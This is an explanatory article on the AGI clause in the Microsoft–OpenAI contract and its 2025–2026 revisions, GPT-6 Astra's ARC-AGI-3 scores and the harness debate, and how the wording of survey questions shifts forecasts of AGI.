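Microsoft began funding OpenAI's research in 2019 in return for the right to sell the resulting technology. Until April 2026, under their agreement, Microsoft would also lose some of its rights if OpenAI reached AGI. A lot of money came to depend on whether that happened. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That figure combines revenue-sharing payments, which AGI could once have ended, with OpenAI's other commercial payments to Microsoft.

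### What a trigger has to do

A contract can make money depend on a future event, but the parties need a way to establish whether the event has happened. This works well in drug licensing, where a small biotech firm often earns a payment when regulators approve its drug. The approval has a date, neither firm can grant it, and the regulator follows published rules and gets no share of the payment. Economists who study contracts distinguish what both parties can observe from what they can verify to an outsider such as a judge. Two partners may both know a job was done badly but be unable to prove it in court.

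With AGI, the parties might not even have observed the same thing, and they had opposite interests in whether it had arrived. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Muppidi and Holmes in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*. Suppose OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and AGI would end the payments. Each year's delay would then cost OpenAI $10 billion. In the earlier example of an AI with ten abilities, the first and last of the four arrival dates were four and a half years apart, so the choice of rule alone would have been worth $45 billion. Both companies could have accepted every test score and still gone to court over which rule to use.

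### A license for "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI announced the partnership in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI needed capital for computing power but thought that building a product would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. As Willison (2026) summarizes the arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be void if OpenAI achieved AGI. This suited an organization that had promised AGI would benefit everyone, because Microsoft's money could pay for the research without giving Microsoft commercial rights to AGI.

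The contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge that it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The contract's definition is therefore as vague as the charter's. That vagueness is tolerable in a mission statement because no payment depends on the wording.

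Vague wording probably seemed a small risk in 2019, because AGI looked remote and, as Fortune noted, some of Microsoft's $1 billion might return to it as cloud purchases. The risk grew as Microsoft's investment rose to $13 billion and the company came to rely on OpenAI's models. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. By choosing OpenAI, it was "taking a massive dependency", and he wanted to be sure that Microsoft had access to the resulting intellectual property.

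No court interpreted the definition. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, and the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". The Information observed that AGI was in the background throughout the trial but was not discussed directly.

### The $100 billion definition

A later agreement, from 2023, added a profit threshold. The companies did not publish it, but in December 2024 The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors, in a passage that Willison reproduces. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion, and it existed because OpenAI limited what investors could earn at the time.

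According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AI had to meet both the charter's definition, outperforming people at most commercially valuable work, and the profit condition. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't declare AGI and walk away while its systems were still unable to earn the investors their full return. The Decoder also cited a source who said Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft would already have lost less from a declaration than the 2019 arrangement implied.

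The reported $100 billion trigger refers to the *ability* to generate profits. Accountants can verify profits already earned, which would make them a much better trigger than "most economically valuable work", but a claim about ability depends on a forecast. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so if it had announced in 2026 that its newest system could earn $100 billion, the two companies would have had to judge that claim from projected sales.

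A trigger based on actual profits would have avoided this argument, but it would have been a poor measure of AGI because profit depends on prices, competitors and the cost of chips as well as on what a system can do. Apple has earned about $100 billion in a single year, largely by selling phones. Two labs with identical models could get different results because one of them was in a price war.

The threshold may also have been rising. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment. A footnote showed an annual increase of 20% starting in 2025. The definition of AGI referred to the maximum that investors could receive, so if the increase applied to that maximum, it also raised the profit threshold. Even if no one's view of intelligence had changed, a $100 billion threshold would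 have passed $200 billion after four annual increases.

The profit condition makes more sense as a payment term. Investors take a risk, collect an agreed maximum, and then have no claim on later profits. Calling that point "AGI" did not change how the returns were calculated. In 2025, OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so there was no longer a maximum on which to base such a definition.

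### A panel to verify the declaration

By then the two companies openly differed over how close AGI was. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that such a benchmark was reachable. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Nadella had dismissed AGI claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real test, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Each side's view matched its financial interest, so even if both were sincere, neither could expect the other to accept its judgment.

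On October 28, 2025, the companies announced new terms. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would end the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, though that access would run out in 2030 in any case. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud service would remain the only one selling access to OpenAI's models for use in other companies' software.

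Microsoft would still keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models built after AGI. It could also pursue AGI itself, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared. The license protected Microsoft more than the panel did, because a dispute over the definition of AGI could no longer cut it off from the models its products relied on.

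The panel solved part of the problem by giving the companies someone to ask and a decision that both could see. But neither company disclosed who would sit on it or, as *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* pointed out, what criteria the members would use. The outcome would therefore have depended heavily on the members' own views, and whoever chose them could have largely decided it in advance. A panel that shared Agüera y Arcas's view would have verified the models of 2023 as AGI, while one that shared Joscha Bach's would have refused until OpenAI's systems learned from far less data.

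A contract can work with loose terms such as "reasonable efforts", which judges and arbitrators regularly interpret. They have earlier cases to guide them, so lawyers can estimate how they will rule. An AGI panel would have had no earlier cases, and it could have confirmed AGI only once.

### Dates in place of AGI

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding from investors including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in the announcements changed the October terms. They specified that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, and this stayed true for two months.

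The April 27 amendment replaced AGI with calendar dates. OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
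| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* reported that the companies had dropped it. Brockman has since said that the term no longer affects the contract. The announcement does not make clear whether the panel kept some role over research methods, but declaring AGI would no longer have the expensive consequences it once did.

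Under the October terms, Microsoft could have lost its revenue share as soon as the panel verified AGI, and OpenAI could have gone on paying indefinitely if the panel never did. The new terms limit both risks. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue at a 20% share. Muppidi and Holmes estimate that without a cap the payments could have reached $135 billion through 2030 if OpenAI met its revenue goals, so the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion, the figure in their title.

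That estimate also assumes that no panel would have verified AGI first. A total of $135 billion implies $675 billion in revenue, and a company selling that much AI would have had a better case for declaring AGI than one that missed its goals. The payments Microsoft gave up were therefore most likely to end early if OpenAI's revenue was high, which is also when they would have been largest. Microsoft also kept its stake in OpenAI, about 27% as of October 2025, so it benefits from some of what OpenAI saves.

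Like the old $100 billion figure, the $38 billion cap limits what Microsoft can collect. This time, the companies did not call the limit AGI, and they can check it by adding up payments.

Fixed dates give the companies certainty, but they apply regardless of what the technology turns out to be. They therefore cannot keep AGI out of a commercial license, which was OpenAI's purpose for the clause in 2019. If OpenAI builds a system in 2031 that meets every definition of AGI in use, Microsoft will have a license to it. The October announcement promised "appropriate safety guardrails" for models after AGI but did not describe them.

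### Other reasons to drop the clause

Each revision of the clause was part of a larger bargain, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not have been what ended it. In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and their talks, which took nearly a year, were the main obstacle, according to Fortune (2025). In 2026, OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that Amazon had already become a distributor for OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. She adds that Microsoft had hinted at disputing the arrangement. Analysts she quotes say the amendment should ease regulators' worries about customers being locked in to Microsoft, which was reducing its dependence on OpenAI by working with Anthropic. Reuters suggests that the payment cap would help OpenAI's case to investors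 before a public offering.

These motives explain the payment cap and the end of exclusivity better than they explain the words "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies could have opened OpenAI's products to every cloud and capped its payments while still letting AGI end those payments early. They removed that possibility, and OpenAI named "greater predictability" among the benefits. A year earlier, Microsoft had already wanted the clause removed. The lack of a definition for AGI as a trigger was very likely one reason for the change, but only the 2019 contract is public in full, and the later ones may contain definitions or procedures that the companies' summaries omit.

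Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, according to The Daily Star, citing The Information. This condition is safer than Microsoft's was because anyone can tell whether a company has listed its shares, and if OpenAI does so first, Amazon will never have to decide what AGI means.

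## GPT-6 Astra, the ARC-AGI tests and the announcement of an AGI era

Once Microsoft's payments no longer depended on AGI, OpenAI could say that AGI had arrived without starting a dispute worth billions of dollars. Its president, Greg Brockman, more or less said so in September 2026, when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. The most striking evidence was the model's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games meant to show how far AI still is from AGI.

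### A test designed to be replaced

Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. He and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests and holds yearly competitions. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". Each version is therefore a benchmark milestone, with a stated test and an expected successor. When version 3 came out, the foundation planned to release a new version every year through version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026).

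Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and each has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. People take about 30 seconds to solve one.

The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through huge numbers of candidate rules. During 2024 the competition record rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Language models that answered immediately did badly, whatever their size. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering, did much better, and ARC Prize (2025) credited the test with pinpointing the moment in late 2024 when AI moved beyond pure memorization. Several models now score 98.5%.

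ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several steps, and each puzzle took people about five minutes to solve. The average person scored 60% and o3 scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), reported that the best competition entry that year reached 24%. The large commercial models then improved rapidly, and Astra scored 95%. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with a system that scored 91.25% offline, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

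Some of this progress probably came from practice. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models had seen enough similar puzzles to gain an advantage, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model matched the numbers to the colors of ARC puzzles in its reasoning. Chollet's definition of intelligence is supposed to discount practice, so high scores on the first two versions became hard to interpret.

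### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. It consists of 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for the competition. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". Players have to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

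The designers kept letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics to make practice less useful.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so a typical person could still fail many of them.

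The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. If the baseline is *h* and an AI takes *a* actions, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with limited extra credit for beating the baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. An AI that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth therefore scores 67%.

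At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning the foundation had picked the measure that gave the result it wanted. The criticism is partly right, because the human figure is based on whether anyone solved a game, while the AI figure also penalizes wasted moves. But the scoring rule can't explain most of the gap. The foundation stops an AI that uses five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so any level it does complete earns at least 4%. A total of 0.5% therefore means Opus 4.6 completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

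ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines recordings of 160 attempts by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to see what went wrong. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to use that knowledge. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it should turn the container before pouring. Both models also mistook new games for older ones such as Tetris and Frogger. Sometimes a model won the first level by luck, then got stuck on the second because it kept following a wrong theory of the game.

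### From 0.5% to 99.9%

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model on July 24. The jump revived the suspicion that developers were training for the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 had improved much less. The model did well with familiar mechanics but scored below its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results didn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

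ARC Prize published Astra's results in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It had tested the model on the 55 hidden games for commercial models, using two harnesses, the software that controls a model's tools, memory and context. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

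| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons before each move, although it does better with no reasoning than with a little, while the reasoning setting hardly matters with the adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stressed.

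The 96.7% also suggests that a large part of the adapter's benefit comes from continuity. A model that can still refer to its earlier moves and replies doesn't have to work out the game again from a page of notes. If the main benefit were preserving hidden reasoning, the adapter should have helped much less when there was hardly any to preserve. Even at "none", the model can work things out in the replies it writes as it plays. Astra's notes were unusually good for this purpose. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where the objects were and which moves to make in what order.

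With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it is harder to beat than the average tester. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize says it had expected that an AI might one day solve the games but would need much more exploration than a person.

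Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they solved. The standard run at maximum effort cost more, $26,098, partly because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to keep reconstructing it.

### Should the model or the whole system be graded?

OpenAI and the foundation had already argued about this in August. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 38.3% with the same two features, compared with its official score of 7.8%. Chollet answered that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. He said general settings were fair if all customers could use them and the company clearly reported them and their cost.

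His distinction matters because a good enough harness can do reasoning that the model would otherwise have to do. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. Researchers at Duke University built a more serious one while working with three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the score stayed at 0%. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got about 99% on the public games from models that did poorly by themselves. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens and use the program to plan its moves, so the people who designed that procedure deserve part of the credit for the score.

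OpenAI's adapter has much less of this problem. It contains nothing about the games, and any developer can switch on the same features. It also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves too.

The foundation defends the standard harness because it allows direct comparison between companies and because a future AGI should be able to manage with a minimal interface. The first reason is better. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra's harness "changes two settings". The Next Web repeated the comparison in its launch coverage but later pointed out that the figures came from different tests. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still an enormous improvement.

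The argument about a minimal interface is weaker because companies can move useful parts of a harness into the product. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report acknowledges that a model may already be using tools on its developer's servers, where outsiders can't see them. It also predicts that the best harness ideas will end up there, just as step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique and became a built-in feature of o1. A score for "the model alone" therefore covers whatever the company has put behind its interface by the time of the test.

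People use whole systems, so a test of what AI can do should grade the whole system, as long as nobody built its harness for the test. For Astra, the relevant figure is therefore 99.9%. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies. The foundation now sensibly publishes both scores, though headlines usually include only one.

### "AGI has arrived"

Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman acknowledged at the launch press briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". He still thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model, and he considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important. In a later interview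 he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

On September 6, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and profits when people expect more from AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, but OpenAI soon used the term in its own marketing.

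ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call it AGI. The foundation had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the fact. But it had also encouraged the belief that a top score would be proof. It named the test after AGI, and an early description of ARC-AGI-3 said that AI was still far behind people and that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* described its data from human players as the "receipt" for the statement that AGI did not exist yet. These statements imply that closing the gap is necessary for AGI, not that it is sufficient, but many readers will have missed the difference.

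Outside experts disputed the claim. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that he was confident Astra would fail at "trivial things" an eight-year-old can do. Two months later, leading models were miscounting coffee mugs in *Humanity's First Exam*, which is the kind of failure he meant. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim by. If she is right, critics also need to name a definition before they can say that Astra falls short of AGI.

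### Comparing Astra with other tests

The AGI Society, an organization of researchers that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold. It then tries to judge the claim by comparing the evidence about Astra with a long list of earlier proposals. One is the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Others include the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which machines have to do the jobs people are paid for.

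For many of these tests, there was little evidence about Astra itself. The report relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and says that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed aspects of general intelligence. It also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its progress on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the launch, but a more capable internal model produced the proof, which Astra formalized and checked. People who say that "AI" can do something often combine the abilities of several systems without noticing, but most definitions of AGI require one system that can do it all.

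The report also includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet at the end of 2024. Marcus bet that AI would not be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it
- understand a new novel equally well
- write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
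- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

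In a comment on Astra's launch, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That looks strict, because ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones, and Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof was an example of the last task. Marcus could reply that the video game task covers "almost any" game and that one proof isn't the whole literature.

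He also told Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, but also criticized Marcus, because he had helped write a published definition of AGI and was now using the ten tasks instead, several of which describe something more like superintelligence. The pass mark supports this last criticism. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, and three of them call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so it would have to do at least one thing that almost no human has done. The UC San Diego professors who argue that AGI already exists do not require this much.

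The list still has an advantage over Brockman's and Huang's statements, because Marcus and Brundage wrote it 20 months before Astra and gave it a passing mark and a deadline. If AI does eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will have lost, whatever he thinks of AGI by then.

### After Astra

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on November 17. The test still distinguishes these models from smaller ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for the leading models depends on the harness, because their scores still differ widely in the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard harness scores of 81.2% for Fable 5.2,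 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon.

In spring 2026, the foundation's technical report cited leading models' limited ability to handle unfamiliar domains as a key reason they fell short of AGI. By September, a model could learn dozens of hidden games in fewer moves than people needed. Training on similar games may have helped, but the report's argument is now much weaker.

The result did not show that Astra learns everything else as well as it learns games. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 41.4% of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, it scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a general ability to learn that determined performance everywhere, a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in the same harness should have raised the other scores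 more.

ARC Prize points out that the games are small and predictable and have definite endings, unlike most of life. The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will look for what the organizers call the "invention gap", according to Faisal. Its tasks will require new ideas rather than known ones. Setting a human baseline will be harder this time because few members of the public can invent something new on request, whereas the foundation could find two people out of ten who would finish an unfamiliar game in 20 minutes.

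## Forecasts of AGI and how the wording moves the date

An arrival date for AGI means little without a definition of what has to happen by then. Since 2023, large groups of well-informed people have given median dates from 2027 to 2116 for events that a newspaper might call the arrival of AGI. Some of the spread reflects disagreement about AI, and some reflects evidence that only the later groups had, but a large survey of AI researchers shows that much of it comes from how the questions were worded.

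### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They ran the survey in the fall of 2023, about a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so its forecasts are now outdated. Its design is still instructive because separate groups answered two versions of nearly the same question.

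One group of 1,714 people gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues asked both groups to ignore work in which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and every occupation by 2116.

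An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job, including a surgeon's and a truck driver's. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, and in any given year its probability should be at least as high. That holds whatever anyone believes about AI, yet the average forecast for full automation was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. A surgeon also has to decide what to do next and take account of everything at once, but the definition covers these because they are tasks too.

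*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) found the same gap among 352 researchers in 2016, and it appeared again in 2022.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions produced different dates, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when they thought about jobs, or may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. The earlier questions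 about specific jobs seem the most likely cause, but their effect can't be separated from the others because the two groups' surveys differed in several ways.Asking half of the people in the tasks group those same questions first would test this.

A second comparison in the survey is cleaner because the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. The others named the years when its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 34 years away with the first format and 17 years away with the second.

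Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of, which is a reason to distrust both 2047 and 2116. Changes between surveys that used the same wording are more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six years.

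Other surveys have set a different standard. The definition in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that standard and still miss the one from 2023 if they failed at some of the remaining tasks, did worse than the better workers, or cost more than people.

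### Fixed tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, tries to avoid vagueness by listing conditions in advance. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. Both require a single unified system to meet every condition, so a developer can't combine separate programs.

| Ability | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
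| Knowledge and reasoning | Get 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns, and reach the top quarter on SAT mathematics | Get 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam called MMLU |
| Practical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
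| Programming | None | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in a test called APPS on the first try |

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus listed median dates of September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger one. The middle half of the forecast for the stronger question ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The weaker question shows how a system can pass a fixed test without the event people had in mind taking place. In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick suggested that AI had met every condition except the video game. He counted results from different systems, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT, which is a looser standard than the question sets. If a model explores the last room of the 1984 game, Metaculus could record that day as the arrival of weakly general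 AI, even if nothing else about AI had changed.

The conditions were stand-ins for general ability, but language models acquired the required skills without the rest of that ability, much as chess programs had done with chess. The stronger question has the same weakness. Longterm Wiki warns that a system could meet all of that question's conditions and still not act independently enough to replace workers. Traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance of yes at 76%.

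The stronger test can also err by being too strict. It would exclude an AI that did every office job in the world but couldn't control a robot well enough to build the model car.

Even when the conditions are detailed, someone has to judge whether they have been met. The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing test competition that no longer runs, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". Under the rules for weakly general AI, as copied by Our World in Data (2023), either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. This resembles the panel in the Microsoft contract, but far less depends on the outcome.

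Forecasts move with the evidence even when the question's wording is fixed. When Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was archived in February 2025, its median forecast was April 2030. A year later the median was April 2033, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and it later returned to 2030. But Mollick noticed that on the weaker question, forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, although AI had since met most of the conditions. They may have concluded that the judges would be strict. They may also have started forecasting what they thought "AGI" ought to mean instead of when AI would meet the written conditions.

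### Professionals and prizewinners

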